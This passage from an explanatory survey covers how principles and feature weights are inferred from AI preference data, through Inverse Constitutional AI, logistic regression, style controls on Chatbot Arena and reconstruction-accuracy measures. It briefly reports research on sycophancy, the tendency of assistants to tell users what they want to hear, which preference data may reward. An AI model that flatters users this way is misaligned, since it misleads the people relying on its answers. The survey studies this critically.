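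As an optional final step, ICAI groups a longer list of high-ranking principles into n clusters and keeps the best principle from each, so that duplicates don't take up places in the constitution.

The household constitution now has three principles, but they conflict on the rice and cactus questions, where one response is more concise and the other warns about a danger. The rule "Select the response that warns about a danger, and otherwise the more concise one" would match all eight labels. ICAI could find this rule only if the model happened to write it when looking at a single pair, because the later steps never combine or rewrite principles. ICAI+, a later version by Clifford and colleagues, has the model rewrite inaccurate principles with conditions and exceptions.

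### Clustering the pairs before writing principles

Kostolansky's thesis (2024) tried the steps in the opposite order. He hoped that pairs decided by the same principle would have similar embeddings, so that each cluster of pairs would need only one or a few principles. He tested this on 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, using two ways of embedding each pair. In one, he embedded a single text containing the conversation, both responses, a mark on the preferred one and a request to describe the annotator's principle. In the other, he embedded the conversation once with each response and subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's.

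He sorted the pairs into 2, 10 or 20 clusters and had GPT-4 Turbo write principles from ten pairs in each cluster. GPT-3.5 Turbo then applied the principles to 30 other pairs from the same cluster. In the runs that produced usable clusters, average accuracy ranged from 52% to 68%. The best cluster reached 83%, or 25 pairs out of 30, in a ten-cluster run that averaged 67%. Even if all ten principles had a true accuracy of 67%, at least one would score that high about a third of the time.

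Kostolansky did not regard the best clusters as a success either. He found that they mostly grouped conversations by topic, and that in a few of them a single principle happened to suit the topic. He wrote that he had in a way discovered "another, more expensive way to do LDA", a standard method for finding topics in a collection of documents.

A test with known answers also suggested that the clusters didn't follow preferences. Kostolansky had a language model relabel 10,000 pairs, half according to a principle about harmlessness and half according to one about helpfulness. If the clusters had followed preferences, each should have contained mostly one kind of label, but nearly all were split about evenly. But the test was harder than he had intended. Some principles didn't suit the conversation, as when the model had to choose the more harmless of two responses to an innocent question.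 In other pairs, both principles favoured the same response, so the label couldn't show which one the model had followed.

As a remedy, Kostolansky suggested writing a principle for each pair and then clustering the principles, which is the order ICAI uses. A principle doesn't have to mention the pair's topic, so the egg and leap year pairs can both produce "select the more concise response".

Kostolansky and Julian Manyika also proposed an iterative version, which Findeis and colleagues describe in their paper. It starts from an existing constitution and repeatedly revises the principles to raise the probability that a language model assigns to the correct label. Probabilities may be less noisy than single votes, but some companies don't reveal them for their models. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, which was weak compared with the best models available in 2024.

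### Making the candidates more general

ICAI can produce principles that are specific to one topic. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran it in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, the candidates included "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (Sahawiq is a hot sauce). They point out that ICAI never improves a candidate after writing it, and that the random draw may choose one like this over better candidates in the same cluster.

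The simpler revision of Inverse Constitutional AI uses a new prompt that encourages the model to write more general principles, and it takes the principle nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one.

Henneking and Beger's more elaborate revision goes back to clustering the pairs. It subtracts the embedding of one response from that of the other, as Kostolansky did, but uses separate embedding models for content, style and sentiment. It keeps only the clusters that are compact and far from the others, selects three representative pairs from each, and has the language model write principles for the three together. When they tested this on data with known principles, at least two of the three pairs came from the same principle in each of the five best groups.

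They compared the versions on three datasets. The first was synthetic. GPT-4o rewrote rejected responses from HH-RLHF to follow one of five principles from Constitutional AI, and the rewritten version counted as the preferred response. The second came from UltraFeedback, which rates responses from 1 to 5, and included only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. The third was an ordinary sample of harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. As a control, they also tested a constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs. The table gives the reconstruction accuracy on held-out pairs.

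| Dataset | Test pairs | Irrelevant principles | Original ICAI | Simpler revision | Elaborate revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | 62.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% | 93.00% |
| UltraFeedback | 500 | 46.95% | 71.20% | 73.80% | 76.20% |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 56.60% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

Only the UltraFeedback gain is large enough to matter. On the synthetic data, two percentage points correspond to a single pair. On HH-RLHF, the three versions are practically equal, and none beats the irrelevant principles by much more than four points. Henneking and Beger note that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair often differ so subtly that people struggle to guess which one the annotator preferred.

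They also used an AI judge to rate how closely the extracted principles resembled the five true ones in the synthetic data. The elaborate revision scored 5.4 out of 10 and the original scored 5.0. But the true principles scored only 5.8 when compared with themselves, so the judge's scores aren't very reliable.

Henneking and Beger did at least as well with a much smaller change. They added the UltraFeedback ratings to the generation prompt of their simpler revision, and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8%, slightly above the elaborate version's. The ratings show how much better one response was than the other, and datasets that record only the choice lack this information.

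### Debating the reasons

In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining each choice in a single pass misses much of the nuance in complex decisions. Their method has several personas debate each comparison, which produces competing reasons for the choice. If the choice is between two short stories, for instance, one persona might point to an original plot and another to the quality of the prose. The method then derives principles from this larger set of reasons.

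The method was tested on two sets of preferences about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the tasks in the MuCE data, which include inventing metaphors, finishing sentences and proposing scientific hypotheses. People judge such work by several qualities at once, so a method that collects more reasons has a good chance of helping.

Kingslin and colleagues used two kinds of executor, an AI judge and a decision tree, to turn the principles into choices. A decision tree is a series of simple tests in which each result determines the next test, so it can make one principle depend on another. For the household pairs, the first test could be whether only one response warns about a danger, and length would be considered only if the answer is no. That would give the right answer on all eight pairs without a more complicated principle.

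Democratic ICAI predicted preferences better, averaged across tasks, than prompting a model to deliberate or using other methods based on principles, though the debate may not have helped on every task. AI judges also preferred its constitutions, but this is weaker evidence because a constitution can read better without being closer to what the annotators wanted.

### What testing can and can't correct

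All these methods rely on a language model to suggest the reasons, so they can find only reasons that the model can put into words. An annotator may like the rhythm of a response, or find it slightly off, in a way that no short description captures. The prompt that Clifford and colleagues use also limits each principle to 20 words, which leaves little room for exceptions. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) starts from the reasons that people give instead of the model's guesses.

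The model is also shown which response won before it explains why, and it can usually produce a reason for either one. If the annotator had preferred "Yes, if you reheat it" in the rice pair, the model could have proposed "select the response that answers directly". A convincing explanation is therefore hardly any evidence of what led to the choice.

Findeis and colleagues designed ICAI so that these explanations need only be guesses, because the AI judge applies each principle to pairs that weren't used to generate it, and the algorithm removes principles that don't help. If someone replaced all the labels with coin tosses, the model would still write sensible principles, but on average they would match only about half the labels. When Findeis and colleagues replaced the testing and filtering steps with a random selection of principles, performance fell more than with any other change they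 tried.

But testing can't add a principle that the model never proposed or that the random draw left out. Findeis and colleagues warn that a dataset can contain a harmful bias that doesn't appear in its constitution. They found no direct evidence of gender or minority bias in their constitutions, but such biases may affect only a small share of pairs. Even if the model proposes the right principle, the coverage threshold may remove it.

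Testing also can't distinguish between principles that get the same votes. If "select the response that answers straight away" had received the same votes as the conciseness principle on all eight household pairs, chance alone would have decided which one appeared in the constitution.

A more serious problem arises when the model that suggests a principle and the model that applies it make the same mistake. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive responses over truthful ones. If the language model also tends to mistake confidence for accuracy, it might explain the annotators' choices with "select the more accurate response", and as the judge it would vote for the confident responses. Its votes would match the labels, so the annotators would appear to have cared about accuracy when they had actually rewarded confidence. Using a different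 model as the judge would reveal this only if that model didn't make the same mistake.

Vague principles can pass for a similar reason. If the annotators' taste is close to the AI judge's own, "select the better response" will score well, although we learn nothing from it about what they liked. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that preferences like these are hard to test, since the judge can reproduce most of the labels without any principles, so they compare a judge using each constitution with the same kind of judge using none.

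## How can choices be explained by regression on readable features?

Inverse Constitutional AI doesn't determine how much each principle should count. The household constitution had one rule for brevity and one for warnings, and on the rice question they favoured different responses. Regression gives each rule a numerical weight. Researchers measure how far the two responses in a pair differ on named features, such as length or friendliness, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those differences. The fitted weights show how much of one feature makes up for a lack of another.

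### What a weight means

Let d₁ be how much more of the first feature response A has than response B, d₂ the same difference for the second feature, and so on. The model is

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β_k d_k), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a readable score, a weighted sum of features that a person chose or can at least name.

Suppose a regression on many household pairs gives a weight of 1.2 to warning about a danger and −0.4 to every extra 50 words. If only one answer about the rice has a warning, and it is 50 words longer than the other, the sum is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The predicted probability that the annotator chooses the answer with the warning is then σ(0.8), or about 69%. If the warning took 150 extra words, the sum would be 0 and the probability would be 50%. At 200 extra words, the sum would be −0.4 and the probability would be about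 40%.

Each weight is a change in log-odds, so a weight β multiplies the odds by e^β. The warning's weight of 1.2 multiplies them by about 3.3. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, adding a warning to one raises its chance of winning from 50% to 77%. If that response already had a 90% chance, the warning raises it only to 97%. A statement such as "warnings add 27 percentage points" therefore has to specify a starting point, and most researchers use an even match or an average over the dataset.

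Weights also depend on the units of each feature. A weight per word is much smaller than a weight per warning, even if length affects more of the choices. To make weights comparable, researchers often divide each feature by its standard deviation, its typical spread across the data, so that every weight corresponds to a rise of one standard deviation.

### Capturing a judge's policy

Psychologists fitted such models to expert judges decades before language models existed, and called the method policy capturing. They gave a judge many cases described by the same few numerical features, recorded the judgements, and regressed them on those features. In 1960 Paul Hoffman called the resulting equation a "paramorphic" representation, meaning that it can reproduce the judgements without resembling the judge's thinking.

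Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged from personality questionnaire scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician's judgements, without using the diagnoses, and the models' average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31. The models applied the same weights every time, whereas people get tired and distracted.

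Robyn Dawes then showed that a linear model could match an expert even with badly wrong weights, provided each weight had the right sign. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reported that models with random weights of the right sign had a correlation of 0.30 with the real diagnoses in Goldberg's data, about the same as the models of the clinicians. Equal weights reached 0.34, and weights fitted to the real diagnoses did better, at 0.46.

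A regression can predict choices well with weights that misdescribe what the annotator values, because features tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two features have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. If one scoring rule gives the first feature three times the weight of the second, and another rule does the opposite, their scores still have a correlation of about 0.95.

### Features chosen in advance

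The first regressions on AI preference data, in 2023 and 2024, used features that researchers had listed beforehand. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used 13 such features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and sufficient detail, plus the length of the response. A language model scored each response from 1 to 10 on each of the 13. The researchers fitted the regression to samples from HH-RLHF and from SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by readers' votes.

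With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights on HH-RLHF were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factuality. The weights are per standard deviation, so a response one standard deviation more helpful than another, and otherwise equal, would win about 56% of the time.

To test the model, Go and colleagues had the small language model Flan-T5 write 16 responses to each prompt and selected the one with the highest score. Claude 2 then compared that response with a random one from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the selected response won 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the scorer (in a single run) and 74% with a version of Flan-T5 as the scorer. Responses selected by an ordinary reward model built on the same version of Flan-T5 won 59% of the time.

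Most of that advantage may come from the scorer rather than the breakdown into features. When Go and colleagues used Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone, the win rate was still 71%, and the difference from 74% is within the margin of error. A general question about helpfulness draws on what the language model learned in training, whereas the ordinary reward model had to learn what people like from a fairly small sample. An outside reward model trained on much more data won 83% of the time.

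Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, investigated whether human preference data encourages AI assistants' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They brainstormed features with help from Claude 2. GPT-4 then compared the responses in 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, answering one question per feature, such as which response was more truthful or agreed better with the user's stated beliefs. They coded each answer as +1, −1 or 0. Comparing responses directly makes small differences easier to detect than scoring them separately, but unlike Go's method, it doesn't produce a score for a single response.

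The regression used 23 features and a prior that pulled weak effects towards zero. It predicted 71.3% of labels on pairs set aside for testing, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same dataset. No single feature moved a response's chance of winning more than about six percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

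The agreement feature combines two questions, one about beliefs the user stated and one about beliefs the user implied. Sharma and colleagues merged them because the regression could not reliably separate their effects. That was reasonable, but it also favored agreement in the ranking, because the sum of two effects was compared with single effects. Other overlapping features, such as "engaging" and "entertaining", stayed separate.

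A positive weight on agreement doesn't show that annotators reward flattery, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined this in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The 2023 regression could not have shown this because it used a single weight for agreement, whether the user was correct or mistaken.

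### Taking style out of a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, the same mathematics serves to remove the effect of a feature. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the leaderboard:

Pr(A beats B) = σ(m_A − m_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here m_A and m_B are the strengths of the two models, and each z is the difference between their responses in one of four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. The regression estimates all the strengths and style weights together, and the leaderboard ranks models by m alone.

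Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If X usually writes longer answers and their length contributes 0.30 of that, the remaining difference in strength is 0.11. At equal length, we would expect X to win only about 53% of votes.

Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect of the four. With the controls in place, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, suggesting that part of GPT-4o-mini's surprising popularity came from how it presented its answers. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the method. Rival leaderboards use similar corrections, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one for length, formatting and the time a response takes to load.

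### Letting the data supply the features

A list of features written in advance can't reveal a preference that nobody thought of. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) introduced a method that finds features automatically. These features predicted preferences about as well as the same number of Go's features, and better when more of them were used.

WIMHF, the method Movva and colleagues present in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also starts without a list of features. It computes an embedding of each response and subtracts one from the other, which leaves 1,536 numbers describing how the responses differ. A sparse autoencoder then compresses these into 32 features, of which only about four are nonzero for a typical pair. The researchers train a new autoencoder for every dataset because responses differ in different ways across datasets.

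WIMHF also changes the autoencoder to allow negative values, so a single feature for "uses emojis" is positive when response A has more emojis, negative when B does and zero when the difference is negligible. The usual kind of autoencoder produces only positive values and zeros, so a zero could mean that neither response has emojis or that B has more. In practice, such autoencoders learned two features for the same property, one for each direction.

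Using 32 features is a compromise. With 128, predictions did not improve and a larger share of the features repeated each other. But the number of distinct features rose, from 24 to 72 on Community Alignment, so an auditor looking for rare patterns might accept the repetition.

To name a feature, WIMHF shows GPT-5 five pairs of responses in which the feature is especially strong and prompts it to describe how the responses differ. It repeats this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. For each description, a smaller model then reads 300 new pairs and decides whether the description fits response A better, response B better or neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's actual values. WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity and discards the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

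Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, only 4.9 passed. The features stayed similar when they changed the embedding model or the random starting point.

However, a description can pass the fidelity check even if it correlates only weakly with its feature. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which explains only about 3% of the variation in the feature. The correction also doesn't adjust for WIMHF choosing the best of five candidate descriptions. The average fidelity was 0.33. Movva and colleagues therefore treat descriptions as a starting point and advise users to read pairs with high, medium and low values before drawing conclusions.

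### From features to preferences

The last step of WIMHF is a separate regression for each feature:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ).

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α accounts for any general tendency to choose A. A rise of one standard deviation in feature j adds β_j to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(β_j). Movva and colleagues mistakenly write that it multiplies the log-odds by exp(β_j), which would have no effect in an even match, where the log-odds are zero.

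On Community Alignment, for example, the feature for direct, practical answers has a β of 0.39. An increase of one standard deviation in this feature multiplies the odds that a response is preferred by about 1.48, which raises a 50% chance to about 60%. But the researchers also report that the feature changes the win rate by 36 points, which looks like a contradiction.

The two figures describe different changes. The 36 points compare pairs in which A is the more direct response with pairs in which B is, at the same difference in length. This feature is zero in 76% of pairs, so its standard deviation is small compared with its nonzero values. If those values were all the same size, moving from "B is more direct" to "A is more direct" would raise the feature by about four standard deviations. With a β of 0.39, that would raise the win rate from about 31% to 69%, a change of 38 points, which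 is close to the reported 36.

Comparing studies also requires putting their effects on the same scale. Sharma's six points measure the change from a tie on a feature to a difference in one direction. WIMHF measures the change from a difference in one direction to a difference in the other, so the same effect would be about 12 points on its scale.

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with ICAI by taking the top ten features from each method on five datasets. In regressions that included one method's ten features and controlled for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features and 28 of ICAI's 50 were significant. When both methods' features were in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21, so each method found something the other missed. ICAI had more significant features than WIMHF on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. WIMHF tended to find specific habits, such as using Markdown formatting, while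 ICAI produced broader principles, such as answering directly with specifics. WIMHF's few active features also capture about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing.

### What the pairs can measure and what the labels express

Only the last step of WIMHF uses the labels. The first two find a dataset's measurable preferences, and the regression finds the expressed ones.

PRISM and Community Alignment show why the distinction matters. Both gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment prompted a single model to give diverse responses.

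Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In 20% of its pairs, only one response declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic, and in 4%, only one gave substantive information about abortion. The responses in Community Alignment were fairly uniform in style but differed in whether they recommended luxury or budget options, famous or hidden sights, and practical steps or a change of mindset.

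The lists of preferences for PRISM and Community Alignment differ partly because of how the researchers generated the responses. PRISM's annotators, for example, could rarely choose between a response that recommended a luxury holiday and one that recommended a cheap holiday. An analyst who looked only at the labels might miss this and conclude that PRISM's annotators care about whether a chatbot engages with a question, while Community Alignment's annotators care about what it recommends.

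The distinction also separates two reasons why an inferred constitution would contain no principle about frugality. In Community Alignment, 14% of pairs differed in whether a response favoured minimalist, budget-friendly and traditional choices, but the estimated effect on the win rate was zero, so annotators showed no preference on average. In PRISM, none of the features that WIMHF described covers such choices, so there is no estimate.

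Annotators' opposite tastes can cancel out to an average of zero, which is one reason Movva and colleagues also fit separate weights for individual annotators. The responses may also differ in ways that no feature captures, because an autoencoder with 32 features leaves out rare differences.

Because measurable preferences don't depend on labels, a developer can examine them before paying any annotators. If none of the features concerns religion or tradition, the developer can generate more varied responses first.

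### How length and lists trade credit

Long responses often contain lists, so a regression has to separate the effects of length and lists on the annotator's choices. For example, an annotator might compare 1,000 pairs of responses in which one response is longer and exactly one contains a list. The longer response has the list in 900 pairs, and the shorter one has it in the other 100. The annotator ignores lists and chooses the longer response 70% of the time.

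If the researcher includes only lists in the regression, lists appear to matter a great deal, even though the whole effect comes from length. The response with a list wins in 630 of the 900 pairs and in about 30 of the other 100, or 66% overall, which gives lists a weight of 0.66.

Including both features solves this problem in principle, but the solution depends on the 100 pairs that separate them. The longer response is expected to win 70 of these pairs, but by chance it could easily win anywhere from 61 to 79. The table shows the weights for three possible results, assuming that the longer response wins exactly 630 of the other 900 pairs.

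| Wins for the longer response in the 100 separating pairs | Weight on length | Weight on lists | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.67 | 0.18 | The annotator likes lists |
| 70 | 0.85 | 0.00 | The annotator ignores lists |
| 78 | 1.06 | −0.21 | The annotator dislikes lists |

Changing 16 of the 1,000 labels is enough to turn the weight on lists from positive to negative. The weights on length and lists add up to 0.85 in all three regressions, so all three make the same prediction for the 900 pairs in which the longer response is also the one with a list. Their accuracy on similar data would barely differ.

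Without the 100 separating pairs, the data would determine only the sum of the weights on length and lists. Weights of 0.85 and 0, 0 and 0.85, or 0.42 and 0.42 would fit equally well. Many regressions penalise large weights, and a penalty on squared weights would favour the even split. Length and lists would then appear to matter equally, but only because of the choice of penalty.

Go's weights may contain a real case. Most of the 13 features are positively correlated with each other, and several are nearly synonyms. The table compares some of the weights on HH-RLHF for the two language models that scored the responses.

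| A higher score means the response… | Weight with GPT-3.5's scores | Weight with Flan-T5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| takes the context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| is readable | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| is easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |

With Flan-T5 as the scorer, ease of understanding gets a positive weight and readability a negative weight of almost the same size. The two features probably measure nearly the same thing and their weights cancel out, so the negative weight is weak evidence that annotators dislike readable responses. The weight on readability changes sign with the other scorer, and annotators' tastes can't explain this because the labels are the same for both. Go and colleagues regard the order of the features as generally consistent between the two scorers, with a few exceptions, and sufficient detail and factuality do rank near the top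 for both. But someone who used these weights to write a constitution would get a rule against readability from Flan-T5 and a rule in favour of it from the other scorer.

WIMHF tests one feature at a time, which mostly avoids swapped credit but leads to double counting. If formal tone and neutral tone usually occur together, each can receive full credit for the same wins, so the effects can't be added up. As a check, Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 remained significant.

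Estimating the effect of one feature at a time can also give results that look contradictory. On Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting, including lists, raises the win rate by 19 points, while a feature described as "no lists or multiple options/steps" raises it by 6. Perhaps the second feature mainly marks pairs in which one response gives a single answer and the other offers several, but we can't tell from the descriptions alone.

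### What controls can and cannot repair

Controlling for length shows which other features go with winning among responses that differ equally in length. It works well if the researcher has measured length properly and the data contains enough pairs in which length and the other features diverge. Movva and colleagues found that, without this control, several of WIMHF's strongest features are versions of length.

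The control for length has to match how length affects annotators' choices. WIMHF assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount. If annotators like another 100 words but dislike another 1,000, a linear term can't capture the reversal, and the regression may wrongly attribute its effect to any feature that is common in very long responses.

Controls can also remove credit for something the annotators wanted. If annotators chose longer answers because the answers were more thorough, controlling for length gives thoroughness too little credit. On a leaderboard, the same adjustment would penalise a model for writing answers that its users had good reason to prefer. The regression can't show whether length distracted the annotators or was part of the quality they valued.

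A regression also cannot control for a feature that nobody measured. Arena notes that better answers may also tend to be more positive, in which case its sentiment controls attribute some of the effect of quality to tone. Accuracy is an especially important omission. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Omissions can also distort the results for measured features. For example, responses about sustainability did very badly on Community Alignment, apparently because the topic had little to do with what the users had asked.

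Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate how much such omissions could matter. They removed each feature from the regression in turn and checked whether the other weights changed. They also repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. Agreement with the user's beliefs remained among the strongest features throughout. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular choice of features, but an unmeasured influence could still be stronger than any feature on the list.

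A larger dataset of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't fix these other problems. Collecting different kinds of pairs can help more. In the example with lists, the margin of error on the list weight is about ±0.23. If the longer response had the list in half of the 1,000 pairs and the shorter response had it in the other half, the margin would fall to about ±0.14. With only ten separating pairs, the margin would be almost ±0.7. Better still, a researcher can rewrite an answer as a list without changing its content or length, then have annotators choose between the two versions.

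## How well do extracted principles reproduce the original choices?

When an AI judge applies an ICAI constitution to new preference pairs, it typically gives the original label about 65% of the time, the average Clifford and colleagues measured over 18 combinations of dataset and model. Guessing would give 50%. People who annotate the same pairs often disagree, so the labels are partly a matter of chance and no list of rules can predict them perfectly. However, the judge might have scored just as well without the constitution.

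### The measures

A principle's coverage (the share of pairs it applies to) and principle accuracy (the share of those it gets right) determine how many labels it can reproduce on its own. If the principle decides every pair it applies to and a coin toss decides the rest, then on average

reconstruction accuracy = coverage × principle accuracy + (1 − coverage) / 2.

For the household assistant, "warns about a danger" covered 37.5% of the pairs and was always right on them. On its own, with the remaining pairs guessed at random, it would reproduce 37.5% + 31.25%, or about 69% of the labels. The conciseness principle applied to all eight pairs and was wrong on two, so it would reproduce 75%. In a larger dataset, a principle that covers 12% of the pairs and is right on 90% of those would reproduce only about 55%. A strong bias in a small part of the data therefore has little effect on reconstruction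 accuracy.

The scores of single principles don't determine the score of the whole list. The household constitution could score anywhere from 75% to 100%, depending on whether the judge puts warnings or brevity first on the rice and cactus questions.

Some methods predict a probability instead of a choice, and researchers often score these by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the chance that the model gives response A a higher probability in a random pair where the annotator chose A than in a random pair where the annotator chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model gives A probabilities of 0.80 and 0.45 in two pairs that A won, and 0.40 and 0.30 in two that B won. Its AUC is 1 because 0.80 and 0.45 are both higher than 0.40 and 0.30. Its accuracy is only 75%, because a probability of 0.45 for A counts as a prediction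 that B will win.

### Chance, and the limit set by disagreement

Guessing matches 50% of the labels on average, but the result varies in small tests. With 65 pairs, guessing will match between about 38% and 62% of the labels in most samples. A rule as simple as always choosing the longer response can also beat guessing. It agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time, according to the *AlpacaEval* documentation.

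AlpacaEval is useful for estimating the upper limit on agreement because several people labelled each pair. One person's choice matched the majority of three others only 65.7% of the time. The annotators were the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a 25-question screening test (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023, *AlpacaFarm*). Without this screening, agreement would probably have been lower.

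The best GPT-4 judge in the AlpacaEval documentation scored 69.2% on the same measure, so a judge can exceed the human figure. It can do this by predicting what most people would choose, because each person's choice also reflects individual tastes and mistakes.

How much better a predictor could do than a single annotator depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair were equally contested and each annotator had a 74% chance of choosing the response that a large crowd would prefer, one annotator would match the majority of three others about 66% of the time, as in the real data. In that case, someone who always chose the crowd's preferred response would match that majority 83% of the time. If instead everyone agreed on 31% of the pairs and opinion were evenly split on the rest, annotators would again match the majority 66% of the time, but no predictor could do better.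 The limit for AlpacaEval therefore probably lies somewhere between 66% and 83%, so a constitution that scores 68% could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

This estimate doesn't carry over to other datasets. On Chatbot Arena, only the visitor who wrote the prompt votes on a pair, so researchers can't use the votes to measure how often two people would agree. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) points out that HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, had items with high disagreement removed before its release. Agreement among the remaining labels would give too high a limit for ordinary data. Where researchers can't measure disagreement, they often compare their principles with a reward model trained on the same labels.

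### Recovering planted principles

Findeis and colleagues first tested ICAI on synthetic data, where they knew the rules behind the labels. Each of their three datasets had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. In the "aligned" dataset, the preferred answers were truthful, helpful and polite, in line with the model's existing biases. The "unaligned" dataset reversed those labels. The "orthogonal" dataset used rules on which the model should be neutral, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry.

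GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote and applied the principles. The table shows the average reconstruction accuracy over six runs and the result for PairRM, a small reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same pairs.

| Dataset | Judge without a constitution | Judge with a constitution | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Unaligned | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Orthogonal | 38% | 87% | 100% |

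The constitutions clearly gave the judge information about the unaligned and orthogonal labels, but they made the judge slightly less accurate on the aligned data. Findeis and colleagues tested each constitution on the same 30 pairs that ICAI had used to write it, so these results show how well ICAI can describe labels it has already seen, rather than predict new ones. They also tested the reward model on its own training pairs, and a model with 400 million parameters can easily memorise 30 labels.

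People can also check a constitution against what they believe about the data, which they can't do with the reward model's perfect score. The paper lists "prefer green over blue" among the orthogonal rules, yet the best constitution for that dataset favours blue in two of its five principles. That constitution matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would be very unlikely if the labels for the ten colour pairs had favoured green. The labels probably favoured blue, so the paper's description of the rule is probably reversed.

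### Why reversed labels make a better test

To test on human labels, Findeis and colleagues used 65 pairs from AlpacaEval to write a constitution of up to five principles and another 65 to test it. Each pair's label was the majority choice of its annotators, with ties broken at random. The researchers then repeated the experiment with every label flipped, and later ran the flipped version on all 648 pairs, using half to write the constitution and half to test it. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions and was the judge.

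| Labels | Test pairs | Judge without a constitution | Judge with a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 73% | 68% |
| Flipped | 65 | 27% | 66% |
| Flipped | 324 | 34% | 61% |

The constitution did not improve the judge's accuracy on the original labels. Companies train models like GPT-4o on similar preferences, so the judge's choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences without it. The 68% accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the principles.

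When the labels are flipped, the judge's default choices are wrong on nearly three pairs in four, so it can succeed only if something in the prompt changes those choices. The constitution raised its accuracy by 39 points on the small test and 28 on the large one.

Part of that gain may not come from the content of the principles. The prompt instructed the judge to follow the principles and to choose at random if they didn't apply. A judge that did so would score about 50% with irrelevant principles, far above 27%. Only the accuracy above 50%, which was 16 points on the small test and 11 on the large one, clearly shows that the constitutions contained information about the labels. Testing a constitution of irrelevant principles, as Henneking and Beger did in their later study, would measure this effect directly.

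The flipped test is also easier than it looks, because flipping every label changes only the direction of the preferences. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the verdicts of the judge without a constitution, the reversed verdicts scored 72% on the small test. A constitution that amounted to "select the worse response" could therefore do very well. Some extracted principles come close to that, such as choosing the response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" or "ends abruptly without a conclusion". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such principles may be enough to make the model take on an "opposite persona" and reverse its preferences even on pairs that no principle covers.

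The rule "select the shorter response" should also do as well as the average constitution on the large test. The longer response wins about 62% of the original comparisons, so this rule should match about 62% of the flipped labels.

The larger test is more reliable. In the smaller one, the judge without a constitution scored almost the same in all six runs, with a standard deviation of less than two points. Scores on different random samples of 65 pairs would typically vary by five or six points, so the runs probably used the same test pairs. If so, averaging the runs would do little to correct for an unusual sample.

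In a further experiment, closer to ordinary use, Findeis and colleagues did not flip any labels. They extracted constitutions from 100 pairs in each half of HH-RLHF and tested them on 1,000 new pairs from the same half. The constitutions improved the judge's performance on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is more direct evidence that extracted principles can help predict real preferences, at least where the annotators' instructions differ from what the judge would assume.

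### Which steps of the algorithm matter

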